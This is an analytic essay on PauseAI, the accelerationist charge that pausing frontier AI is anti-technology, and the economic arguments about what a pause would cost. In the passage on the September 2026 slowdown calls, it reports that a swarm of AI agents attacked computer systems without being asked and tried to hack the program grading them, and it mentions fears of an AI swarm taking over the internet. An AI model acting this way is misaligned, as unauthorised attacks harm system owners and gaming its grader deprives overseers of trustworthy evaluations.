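# PauseAI's argument that pausing frontier AI is not anti-technology

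## What PauseAI is and why it is called anti-technology

PauseAI is an international protest and lobbying movement. It wants governments to halt the training of the most powerful general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) systems until developers can show that such systems are safe. Its organisers say this would leave other technology alone, including most existing AI. Their sharpest opponents are the accelerationists, who believe that AI and technology in general should advance as fast as possible. Accelerationists regard opposition to the most powerful technology of the age as opposition to technology itself, however PauseAI's members describe themselves. The argument over labels has obscured the factual part of this dispute.

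### The movement and its American namesake

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023. According to his biography on the podcast Clearer Thinking, he is a database engineer who has run a software firm and co-founded an open-source platform for online democracy. He put his job on hold, according to PauseAI's *About Us* page, because he could no longer ignore the existential risks of AI, which include human extinction. PauseAI first protested outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. It later protested at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco in February 2024, and in thirteen countries before the Seoul summit in May 2024.

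PauseAI remains a small movement. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a 2026 appeal for funds, it described a London march of 300 people as the largest AI safety protest to date and said its money would run out in October 2026. A later donation was expected to extend that by two months. Meindertsma now chairs the board. The chief executive is Maxime Fournes, a former machine learning engineer who became alarmed after the release of GPT-3.5 in 2022, joined PauseAI a year later and led its French chapter. PauseAI announced his appointment in late 2025 in *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*.

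PauseAI US is a different organisation from PauseAI, so it helps to check which of the two a quotation about technology comes from. Holly Elmore founded PauseAI US after the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter in March 2023 asking laboratories to stop training their largest models for six months. She explains in the institute's profile, *Holly Elmore*, that after the letter she saw an approach nobody was trying. The group registered as a Californian non-profit in January 2024. Elmore calls it "a separate legal entity from the other PauseAIs" in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*.

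The two groups want the same treaty but differ over how to get it. PauseAI US tells its donors that most of its benefit will probably come from shifting the range of opinions that politicians treat as respectable, which would make milder safety measures easier to pass. Elmore also criticises individuals in public and believes it is wrong to work for the AI companies or defend them. Fournes and his colleagues prefer the approach described in PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*. In 2026, PauseAI's chief executive sent an email withdrawing support from the American leadership because attacks on people's character do not fit a commitment to non-violence. A volunteer posted the email on the forum LessWrong under the heading *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. Many readers there found this use of "non-violence" strange, though several of them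 still welcomed the separation.

### What it asks for

PauseAI asks governments to sign a treaty that bans developing general AI systems more powerful than today's. The ban would last until researchers know how to build provably safe AI and such systems are under democratic control.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, together with those in training to surpass them. The models it covers therefore change over time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was frontier AI when Meindertsma founded PauseAI, but it has not been for a long time. Narrow AI means a system built for one kind of task. The usual example is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. However good it becomes at that task, it cannot write a letter or plan a cyberattack.

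Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common estimate multiplies three numbers: the model's parameters (the adjustable values inside it), the tokens or word-fragments of text it learns from, and six, which is roughly the number of operations per parameter per token. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens. That gives

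6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

A company can calculate this figure before training starts, which is why lawmakers often use it as a threshold. But it measures how much goes into training a model, and only indirectly what the model can do.

PauseAI targets frontier AI because it fears that if companies keep building more powerful systems, one will eventually pose an existential threat. In PauseAI's *FAQ*, the organisers state that they do not think current models pose such a threat, and that the next ones probably will not either. Nobody knows in advance which system will, so they want companies to stop building more powerful ones early. The pause would not cover narrow systems, which they do not see as part of this progression.

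### The slowdown calls of September 2026

For three years, only outsiders and a few academics asked the leading AI laboratories to slow down. Then, on 12 September 2026, the head of one of those laboratories did too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave two reasons for changing his mind (Amodei, 2026). First, since the summer, AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same inclinations could take over the entire internet.

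He proposed three steps. Each frontier company would admit outside evaluators and give them the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Democratic governments would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China.

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counted nine hours from the essay to the last of the big endorsements. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX had absorbed the AI developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

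Others opposed a coordinated slowdown, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips used to train most of these models. Three days after the essay, Huang told a San Francisco conference to "run as fast as you can", according to the Guardian's report as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). He put the chance of an AI doomsday at zero and suspected the other executives of ulterior motives, according to Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. Only weeks earlier, he had advised laboratories to pace themselves if they felt out of control, as Dina (2026) pointed out in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*.

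MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reported that President Trump called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" for them. According to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026), he refused a slowdown mainly because he sees AI as a contest with China that the United States must win with as little regulation as possible. David Sacks, a former official of his administration, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. He wrote that if they did not, everyone would know the whole thing was a bid for regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself.

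The industry has not come to share PauseAI's view. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". According to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), Altman likewise insisted that pacing is not stopping and that progress would remain rapid. Amodei argues that a pause made little sense when people first proposed it in 2023, because they could have learned little about controlling strong models from the weak ones of the day. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now wants perhaps an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. He also thinks that democracies acting alone can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects would overtake them if they slowed further.

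Amodei's follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), made the disagreement clear. It appeared on 30 November, the same day as the report *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and some pacing of the frontier as a whole. But he described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build the technology first, its benefits are great, and he believes it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe the technology could be built safely.

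As a first experiment, Anthropic promised that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research into more capable successors. People who favour a pause thought this was too little. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had already compared Amodei's September plan to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) revised the second figure to 85. Lifland (2026) objected more politely in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, arguing that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows. Lifland concluded that the United States should pause AI research as soon as it can and use the time to negotiate.

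PauseAI saw September as an opportunity. In *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything*, Fournes urged people who work in AI safety to drop everything else for a few days and phone journalists and legislators, and called on Trump to negotiate a pause treaty with Xi Jinping. The French chapter announced a march through Paris on 14 November, from the American embassy to the Chinese one (Boero, 2026, *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris*).

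### "Decels", degrowth and three different charges

The word "decel", short for "decelerationist", comes from effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that took shape on Twitter in 2022. The movement's followers use it as an insult for anyone who wants to slow AI or technology, and its resemblance to "incel" makes it more insulting. Hardly anyone willingly calls themselves a decel. The word covers both people who would destroy every computer and people who would delay one training run.

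Degrowth, by contrast, is a position that people do hold. Its advocates, mostly ecological economists and others on the green left, want rich countries to cut their use of energy and materials until the economy fits within ecological limits, through a planned, democratic process that also reduces inequality. The anthropologist Jason Hickel, one of the best-known advocates, stresses that the aim is to reduce resource use. He considers a fall in measured output a likely consequence, and thinks a fair society could absorb it. Accelerationists who accuse PauseAI of degrowth usually mean, more crudely, that it favors stagnation.

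*Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), an article in Fortune, also labelled PauseAI one of two "anti-AI groups" facing questions after an attack on Altman. PauseAI condemned the attack as morally wrong. It is easy to go from "anti-AI" to "anti-technology", and people who do so tend to combine three separate accusations.

Some critics accuse PauseAI's supporters of disliking technology itself. The accusation is common enough that PauseAI answers it in its FAQ, where the organisers say most of them consider themselves techno-optimists. A critic in the forum thread *What are some criticisms of PauseAI* alleges that many in the movement want a coalition with every opponent of AI work, including "neo-Luddites", named after the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. That is one person's impression, and people can join a coalition without sharing all of each other's opinions.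 Holly Elmore's own remarks are better evidence. In *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, she says that whether technology as a whole is good or bad is beside the point, and that she is not much concerned if her audience comes away with a picture of AI tilted towards its dangers. These remarks suggest indifference to the question more than hostility, though a listener might mistake them for technophobia.

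A second accusation is that PauseAI wants a smaller economy. This would be true if PauseAI saw lost output as a gain, or at least as no great loss, but nothing in its demand implies that. Degrowth advocates want lower resource use to last because it is the purpose of their policy, whereas PauseAI sets conditions for ending its ban. It may be impossible to meet a condition as strict as "provably safe", though, and a permanent ban would reduce output by the same amount whatever PauseAI intended.

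The remaining accusation is that a pause would slow progress, whatever its backers feel about technology. Their sincerity doesn't answer this accusation, because it concerns the effects of a pause rather than their motives. If frontier AI is about to drive most advances in medicine and science, halting it would delay those advances, even if every narrow AI system continues unaffected.

Amodei's position in September shows that wanting to slow AI does not by itself prove a dislike of technology. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he still wants it to develop more slowly. He shares much of PauseAI's fear and has no interest in calling anyone a decel, but he rejects a full pause because he thinks it would sacrifice too much, including AI's great benefits.

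## PauseAI's case that a pause serves progress

PauseAI's members deny that a pause would sacrifice progress. In the FAQ, PauseAI's organisers tell people who suspect them of being scared of new technology that many members work in AI development or love gadgets. They write that these members had been excited about what AI could do for humanity, and that many found it painful to accept that it might be an existential risk. They add that most future models would stay legal because the pause would ban only the largest general-purpose systems.

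This answers the charge of disliking technology but not that of slowing progress, which PauseAI US has addressed more directly. Holly Elmore and Felix De Simone, its organising director, wrote an essay called *Pausing AI is progress* for the movement's newsletter. They present a pause as a form of progress itself rather than as a sacrifice worth making for safety.

### Safety as part of progress

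PauseAI begins with the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that lost a door panel in mid-flight in January 2024. The group grants that the model, which was new and had unusually complex controls, could be called progress. But it argues that the progress people want most in aircraft is safety, to the point where nobody has to think about it, and that a plane is no advance if it reaches the market sooner because its makers cut corners. According to PauseAI, AI companies are cutting corners too, because they are racing one another to build superhuman systems. A pause would relieve that pressure and let developers "make the technology right instead of just fast".

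Someone who puts the risk of extinction near zero can accept all of this, because a model that helps fewer fraudsters and hackers is a better product. But the comparison supports careful development, and a general halt is a much bigger step. After the panel blew out, American regulators grounded the planes with that design for almost three weeks while airlines inspected them. Boeing did not have to stop designing aircraft. The regulators could act so narrowly because they knew what a safe plane looks like and the accident had revealed a fault while there was still time to fix it.

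Elmore doubts that there will be such a warning with AI. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, an interview from early 2024, she worried that "the next warning shot is the shot". She also rejected waiting for the perfect moment to pause, which she compared to braking just before a cliff when nobody knows where the cliff is. These are good reasons to stop early, but only for someone who thinks that AI development would at some point become catastrophic.

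### The two errors

Elmore and De Simone accuse accelerationists of two errors. The first is to put all technology into one category, regardless of what each technology does. Elmore had already made this argument at length in *The "technology" bucket error* (2023). A bucket error, a term she takes from Anna Salamon, means treating separate things as one. In Salamon's example, a girl thinks that being a writer requires spelling correctly, so she takes a spelling correction to mean that she can't be a writer. Elmore thinks people make the same error with "technology", a word that covers ploughs, hair clips, computer viruses and the glucose monitors that keep diabetics alive. These things have too little in common for anyone to predict what one of them will do from the record of technology as a whole. In her view, people who distrust all technology make the same mistake, and she adds that technological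 progress has so far done more good than harm.

The second error is hindsight bias. Accelerationists conclude that the next technology will turn out well because the steam engine and the internet did. Elmore points to the cases they leave out, such as nuclear and chemical weapons, and asks whether banning or restricting those has held the world back. She suspects that many enthusiasts avoid the question by treating weapons as a separate category.

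Neither point depends on how likely extinction is. Matthew Barnett, who denies that AI's risks set it apart from earlier technologies, commented under Elmore's essay that he mostly agreed with it. But he defended "technological progress is good" as a rule of thumb that strong evidence can override, much as most people treat "lying is bad". This seems right. The two errors show only that nobody can infer AI's safety from the history of the steam engine, so PauseAI still has to show that AI is an exception.

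Julian Hazell, another commenter, explained how someone could expect AI to be wonderful and still refuse the gamble. If there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 90% chance of an age of abundance, AI will probably turn out well, but the stakes are so high and a catastrophe would be so hard to reverse that someone could still reject those odds. The argument gets weaker as the chance of catastrophe shrinks.

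### Goals of its own

Elmore and De Simone argue that AI is an exception because it could have agency. Every earlier technology, they say, extended human brains and hands, and none had goals of its own. Superintelligence might have goals that conflict with ours and be far better than we are at planning and gathering resources. They therefore compare it to a species competing for the same niche, and cite the arrival of modern humans in Ice Age Europe, after which the Neanderthals fared badly.

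This step of the argument holds only if the risk is substantial. The Neanderthal example is irrelevant if companies can't build such a system, or if the system would almost certainly pursue its makers' goals. Elmore and De Simone rely on surveys in which AI experts gave a significant chance of extinction. PauseAI's FAQ gives AI researchers' mean estimate of a very bad outcome as about 14% and their median as 5%, because a minority with high estimates pulls up the mean. Safety specialists average 30%, though their answers range from 2% to 97%. PauseAI warns that both groups may be biased, since people enter AI safety because they are worried and enter AI because they are hopeful.

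The organisers then ask whether you would board a plane if its engineers gave it a 14% chance of crashing. The median of 5% would make the point nearly as well, since few people would accept that risk either. The weakness of the comparison is that a passenger who stays at home loses only a trip, whereas accelerationists believe that pausing AI would lead to a great many deaths.

Elmore's own estimate is much higher. In mid-2026, she told Shapira in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic* that it was probably 50 to 60% by now. She added that her case doesn't depend on disaster being more likely than not.

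Joep Meindertsma, PauseAI's founder, has given a different reason for singling out AI. In Clearer Thinking's *Should we pause AI development* (2024), the host, Spencer Greenberg, objected that electricity and the internet had also led to thousands of other technologies. Meindertsma replied that electricity and the internet are near the root of something like a video game's skill tree, and people build upwards from them, while AI could discover entirely new branches, perhaps even a deeper physics. This argument is awkward for PauseAI because if AI can produce more inventions than any earlier technology, halting it gives up more than halting any of them would have. Accelerationists can use his answer almost word for word to argue against a pause.

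Elmore and De Simone also compare themselves to campaigners for nuclear disarmament, whom hardly anyone accuses of opposing progress. The comparison shows that a person can oppose one technology without opposing technology in general, but it doesn't establish that AI resembles a warhead. A warhead is good for little except destruction or the threat of it, while the same frontier model might help one user attack a computer network and another find a drug. Elmore draws a better parallel in the Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting*, where she takes the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as her model partly because it gives countries without nuclear programmes the civilian benefits of nuclear technology. An AI treaty could do the same only if developers can separate the benefits of frontier AI from its dangers.

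The last argument in *Pausing AI is progress* applies even if AI kills no one. If researchers solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people want, someone must still decide whose values it serves. And because a superintelligence would judge better than we do, we might defer to it in drafting laws and then in planning the future, until it made every large decision. People would be alive and perhaps happy, but they would be "a domesticated species". The argument can persuade only readers who expect superintelligence to arrive and who care more about human control than about comfort.

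### The conditions for resuming

Fear of this outcome explains why Elmore and De Simone regard solving alignment as necessary but not sufficient. They list further conditions that "might need to be met" before anyone considers building superintelligence:

- National and global institutions have guardrails for it, and people have strong reason to trust them.
- People have thought very carefully about its role and have plans to keep human decision-making in areas such as law and politics.
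- They have weighed the plausible outcomes against an indefinite pause.
- They have plans for its effects on society, such as global job loss.
- They have plans to keep it out of the control of private companies and of single countries with nationalist aims.
- Humanity has broadly agreed to build it, for example in a global referendum.
- The culture has changed, so that people think more deeply about the future and include later generations in their moral concern.

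They connect the list to the "Long Reflection", the philosopher Toby Ord's name for a period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, would take its time deciding what it ultimately values.

The list is much more demanding than PauseAI's FAQ, which sets two conditions, provable safety and democratic control. It is also more demanding than Elmore's position in her Future of Life Institute profile, where she wants a pause until there is representative oversight and developers can proceed safely. Some of the conditions are ordinary political tasks. For example, a government could draw up a plan for job losses within a few years. Others have no precedent. There has never been a global referendum, and it is hard to say who would certify that a change of culture was complete. The internet could not have met these conditions, but Elmore and De Simone would presumably reply that it didn't have to,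 because it was never going to have goals of its own.

It is unclear whether "pause" still describes a halt that might last until all this has happened. Greenberg raised a similar concern with Meindertsma, suggesting that a company founder would find the proposal frustratingly vague. Meindertsma agreed that it was a bit vague. He did not know when to "press play" and was not convinced that anyone can build provably safe AI. He could not define such AI exactly, though he thought experts could agree on a standard. His main defence was that governments can reverse a pause, but nobody can reverse the creation of superhuman intelligence.

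Elmore has been blunter. She told the Future of Life Institute podcast that campaigners do not owe companies criteria for restarting, because companies owe the public a reasonable guarantee of safety. She suggested taking "maybe even a century", and said she would feel much better about going ahead if humanity then voted to take the risk. She told The Inside View that if fifty years of pausing produced no progress on safety, it would be clearer that the world should stop. She also said there that she would stop campaigning for a pause once safety was solved, which is hard to reconcile with the longer list. In 2026 she still held out the possibility of resuming, telling Shapira that after stopping the train "maybe we restart it and we go somewhere cool eventually".

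PauseAI answers that a halt is a pause if people can lift it, however long it lasts. That use of the word is defensible, but most people who hear "pause" will imagine something shorter, like the six months in the 2023 open letter, so "moratorium" would mislead fewer of them.

The length of a pause also matters to the claim that it serves progress. Safe AI after ten years would be much better than safe AI after a hundred. Elmore and De Simone promise that a pause would be full of research, learning and innovation, but many safety researchers at the AI companies believe they need the most advanced models to test their methods. Elmore finds it suspicious that this belief also earns their employers billions. She would like research into AI that is safe by design to get money and attention on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but she admits that she doesn't really understand how the leading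 proposal would work. She may be right to hope that a pause would be productive, but she has not yet shown that it would be.

When the podcast's host objected that a century without advanced AI might leave humanity less able to cope with pandemics or climate change, she answered that rushing to build it was far more dangerous than either. More than one person in AI safety has told her that they oppose a pause because they might die before AI cures death. To her, everyone living out a natural lifespan "seems pretty great". She accepts that delay has drawbacks but considers them small compared with the risk, so this part of her case depends on the risk being substantial.

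### Who the members are

PauseAI says most of its members consider themselves techno-optimists, but it cites no survey, and no public one seems to exist. The description probably fit the early movement. In 2024, when PauseAI's largest protest had drawn perhaps 20 people, Meindertsma told Clearer Thinking that many of the protesters were AI engineers, software engineers or others with technical backgrounds, and that he was trying to attract a wider range of people. He also said nobody should pause too early, because AI systems can be very valuable.

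The membership has since become more varied. Elmore describes PauseAI US as a coalition of people who want a pause for whatever reason. It includes artists worried about copyright and their jobs, members of the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA who want to protect their digital identities, climate activists, campaigners against deepfakes, and diplomats concerned about inequality between rich and poor countries. She sees this variety as a great strength, since all of them would gain if companies stopped building more powerful models. PauseAI also endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call to keep humans in charge of AI, alongside SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

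An actor who doesn't want a studio to copy her face may be neither opposed to technology nor optimistic about it. Some supporters worry that the movement will lose its focus on extinction. A maths teacher who helped found PauseAI Australia sees a real risk that it will become simply anti-AI. He estimates that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other grievances, and says that he and his colleagues keep bringing the conversation back to extinction. A sympathetic marcher in London complained that PauseAI's speaker there had not mentioned extinction. The leadership counts being mistaken for Luddites among the main ways the movement could fail, and treats supporters who describe themselves in anti-technology terms as a warning sign. The teacher's figure is a guess about one country, but it suggests that the FAQ's description of supporters as technology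 lovers who reluctantly want a pause fits the founders better than the recruits.

The leaders' recent remarks are mostly about AI. When he was appointed chief executive in late 2025, Fournes told PauseAI's newsletter that he was in a race against people trying to build "a God-like entity" that would most likely kill everyone. Elmore speaks more often about technology in general. She thinks the Luddites' bad reputation is undeserved, because they broke machines to bargain over their livelihoods and not out of fear. In 2026 she told Shapira that some people who favour a pause feel it is "too weird" not to support a new technology, and that her group tries to make withholding support feel more normal.

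Elmore is also less protective of other kinds of AI than the FAQ is. She told the Future of Life Institute podcast that narrow AI is not her target, but she would not say the movement was committed to exempting other areas if restrictions on hardware or algorithms proved necessary. In mid-2026, when the White House restricted foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's newly released model Fable, she approved, believing that the real aim was to withdraw the model. When Shapira, a member of PauseAI US, was reluctant to give up what AI had brought him since 2022, Elmore answered that surviving many rounds of Russian roulette is no reason to keep playing.

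## The accelerationist case that pausing AI means halting progress

"The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published in October 2023, is probably the best-known accelerationist text. He writes that society has endured a sixty-year campaign "against technology and against life". 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* quotes his names for this campaign, which include "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "de-growth". Elsewhere in the manifesto, he names the enemy as "deceleration, de-growth, depopulation". He also calls it "a form of murder" to hold back AI that would have saved lives.

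The manifesto doesn't mention PauseAI, which was five months old at the time, and Andreessen insists that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. But he presents existential risk and degrowth as two names for one campaign, so his readers could easily conclude that anyone who worries about extinction also wants a smaller economy. Elmore and De Simone complain that accelerationists lump all technologies together, and Andreessen does the same with objections to technology. He has a commercial interest in the matter because his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, which published the manifesto on its website, invests in AI companies.

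The founders of effective accelerationism, Guillaume Verdon and a pseudonymous writer called Bayeslord, also have a broader target than PauseAI. Verdon is a physicist who posts as "Beff Jezos" and whose company Extropic designs AI chips. The founders' *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* starts from the thermodynamic idea that life arose because matter rearranges itself to capture energy from its surroundings.

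Most followers seem to hold a simpler view. A contributor to the LessWrong thread *What is up with e/acc* describes them as apolitical people who like new technology and expect it to make lives longer and better. To them, someone who would slow or ban AI is like someone who would ban penicillin. They consider a rogue AI so unlikely that the lives AI saves would far outnumber the expected deaths. In another discussion, *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a defender of the movement attributes this confidence to a belief that markets push AI towards good behaviour. The defender also rejects as a smear the idea that e/acc would accept an AI that kills everyone.

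The penicillin comparison depends on how many deaths a pause would cause and how many it would prevent. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If frontier AI could prevent half of those deaths from the first day of a ten-year pause, which is a very generous assumption, 300 million people would die whom AI could have saved. Extinction would kill about 8 billion, so the pause would still save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 4 percentage points. Someone who shares AI researchers' median estimate of 5% could reasonably support or oppose a pause, while someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand should side with e/acc.

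### If AI comes to drive most growth

Matthew Barnett, who defended "technological progress is good" as a rule of thumb in his reply to Elmore, has made a stronger argument in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. He too has a commercial interest, having co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work throughout the economy. In the essay, which is directed at pause advocates in general, he accepts that they see themselves as pro-technology with AI as the single exception. But he thinks this position will become less credible as AI accounts for more and more of economic growth.

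His reasoning comes from standard growth theory. An economy makes things with capital (machines, buildings, software) and labour. Adding machines without adding workers helps less and less, because each new machine has fewer people to run it. If AI can do the workers' jobs, however, an economy can build its own labour force, and this limit disappears. In the simplest version, output then rises in proportion to capital, and the yearly growth rate is

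g = sA − d

where s is the share of output that people invest, A is the output that each unit of capital yields in a year, and d is the share of capital that wears out. If people invest 30% of output, each unit of capital yields 0.5 and 5% wears out, the economy grows by 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 10% a year, and it keeps doing so.

Barnett expects AI that can replace human labour to raise growth rates tenfold or more. AI would then produce nearly all new inventions and improvements in living standards, so exempting other technologies from a pause would preserve very little progress. He compares a pause today to a pause on electricity in 1880, which would have held back most other technologies.

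PauseAI would naturally answer that narrow AI would continue to produce inventions. For several years, AI's most impressive scientific results came from narrow systems such as AlphaFold. In mathematics, this changed in 2026, when a counterexample from Anthropic's general-purpose model Fable showed that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao analysed it in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026). In November, a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers, as The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026). Both results came from general-purpose frontier models, and PauseAI wants to stop the development of successors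 to such models.

That is good evidence for Barnett, but the models that produced the proofs already exist, and a ban on more powerful ones would not remove them. Mathematics is also unusually easy to speed up, because a proof needs no laboratory, factory or planning permission.

### How fast growth might be

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Moll and Imas accept both the growth model and the progress in mathematics. They say an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way, and link to OpenAI's solution of a problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. But they doubt that the economy will follow nearly as fast. Growth is now about 2% a year. They consider 4 to 5% a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, and anything above 10% extremely unlikely. Amodei, by contrast, has said AI could push growth to 10 or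 15%.

Moll and Imas argue that explosive growth would require five things at once:

- Automation has to be fast and reach the whole economy.
- People have to keep spending heavily on the things that machines can make.
- Someone must be able to buy the output, and firms must invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the gain.
- AI has to automate research itself, so that technology improves explosively.

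The second condition is the least obvious. If AI makes legal advice and software almost free, people will spend more of their money on things that are still expensive, such as land or the company of other people. Those things then make up most of the economy, and their slow growth limits overall growth.

Moll and Imas stress that their figures are very uncertain and that they are not making a forecast. They have, however, bet money that American output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. The bet is safer than their main claim, because they could win it even if growth reached 12%.

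Their baseline still supports much of Barnett's claim. If growth rises from 2% to 4.5% and AI causes the whole increase, AI accounts for 56% of growth, which is a majority but well short of "nearly all". At 10% growth, the share would be 80%.

Andreessen, who co-leads a Federal Reserve task force on jobs and productivity, now sounds more cautious than Moll and Imas. *How tech leaders could shape the Fed's thinking on AI* (Brown, 2026) reports that he predicted at a conference in November that "both utopians and the doomers are going to be disappointed" by AI's economic effects. He said that health care, education and housing "are not legally allowed to have rapid change", so growth may hardly rise. If regulation keeps AI out of hospitals anyway, pausing frontier AI would cause fewer deaths than his 2023 manifesto suggested. He would presumably reply that governments should remove the regulation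 and reject a pause. Hospitals are already benefiting from some AI, however. The head of a large American health system told the same conference that software for transcribing appointments saves some doctors two to four hours of paperwork a day.

### What ten years would cost

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the growth rate. An economy growing at rate g for ten years multiplies its output by (1 + g)¹⁰. Suppose a pause holds growth at 2% for the whole decade:

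| Yearly growth without a pause | Output after ten years (today = 1) | How far below this a paused economy would be |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.22 | no difference |
| 4.5% | 1.55 | 21.5% |
| 10% | 2.59 | 53% |

These losses are large, and at 10% growth people would give up more than half of what they could have had. But output in the paused economy still rises by 22%, so this is forgone growth rather than degrowth, and nobody has to become poorer than they are today.

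If developers resumed after a ten-year pause and growth then rose to the higher rate, the economy would reach each level of output later than it would have without the pause. The delay would be about five and a half years at 4.5% growth and about eight years at 10%.

The table assumes that growth would jump to its new rate immediately. Moll and Imas expect a gradual rise, which would reduce the loss over the first ten years. The table also leaves out any disaster that a pause prevents, and anything that output does not measure, such as extra years of healthy life.

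The most doubtful assumption is that growth would stay at 2% during a pause. A commenter on Barnett's essay expects growth comfortably above 5% even if AI's basic intelligence stopped improving in 2027, because companies would spend years adapting existing models to robots and other uses. The commenter thinks robots will replace at least a tenth of manual labour by 2030, with or without a pause. Barnett is confident that they won't, and adds that limits on chips would slow robotics too. If the commenter is right and a paused economy grows at 5%, it would end the decade 37% smaller than one growing at 10%, and slightly larger than one growing at 4.5%. The economic loss from a pause therefore depends heavily on how much unused value remains in existing models, which neither Barnett nor the commenter has a good way to measure.

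### Whether a pause would ever end

People who think the world could do without advanced AI often point to nuclear power. In 1978 many Americans regarded it as the energy source of the future. No reactor whose construction began in the United States after that year entered service until 2023, largely because regulation had made new plants too expensive. This probably slowed growth somewhat, but other industries kept growing and producing inventions. Governments and public opinion have held back other technologies too. Opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even research into geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Medical regulators almost never allow trials that infect volunteers on purpose to test a vaccine. Chinese authorities arrested a researcher who had edited the genes of human embryos that became babies.

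These cases show that one industry can stop without stopping the rest of the economy. They are weaker evidence about AI, because none of the blocked technologies was about to automate research in other industries. Utilities that could not build reactors burned coal and gas instead. If Barnett is right about where growth will come from, the economy would have no comparable substitute for frontier AI during a pause.

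The same history also makes the word "pause" less reassuring, since some of these halts have lasted around fifty years. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett noted that nobody knows whether governments will ever lift their bans on human cloning and on editing genes that children inherit. He thought there was a considerable chance that a pause on AI would also last indefinitely.

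The pseudonymous author wolajacy (2026) takes this worry much further in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, an essay that discusses the Pause AI movement by name. wolajacy argues that if progress comes mainly from using more computing power, only two forces drive AI forward. These are Moore's law, the long-run trend towards cheaper computing, and investment, which has grown so quickly because investors expect it to keep growing. A pause would break that expectation, and investors' confidence is hard to restore once lost. wolajacy therefore concludes that "a pause probably equals an AI winter", a period when the field loses funding and interest, as it did in the 1970s and late 1980s. Reversing the title of a well-known book about AI risk, wolajacy writes that "if no one builds it, everyone dies", and considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate existential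 risk.

Three weeks earlier, Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, had dismissed the fear that AI development would never restart after a pause. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she compares people with this fear to someone on fire who refuses to let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters think, people will not forget about it.

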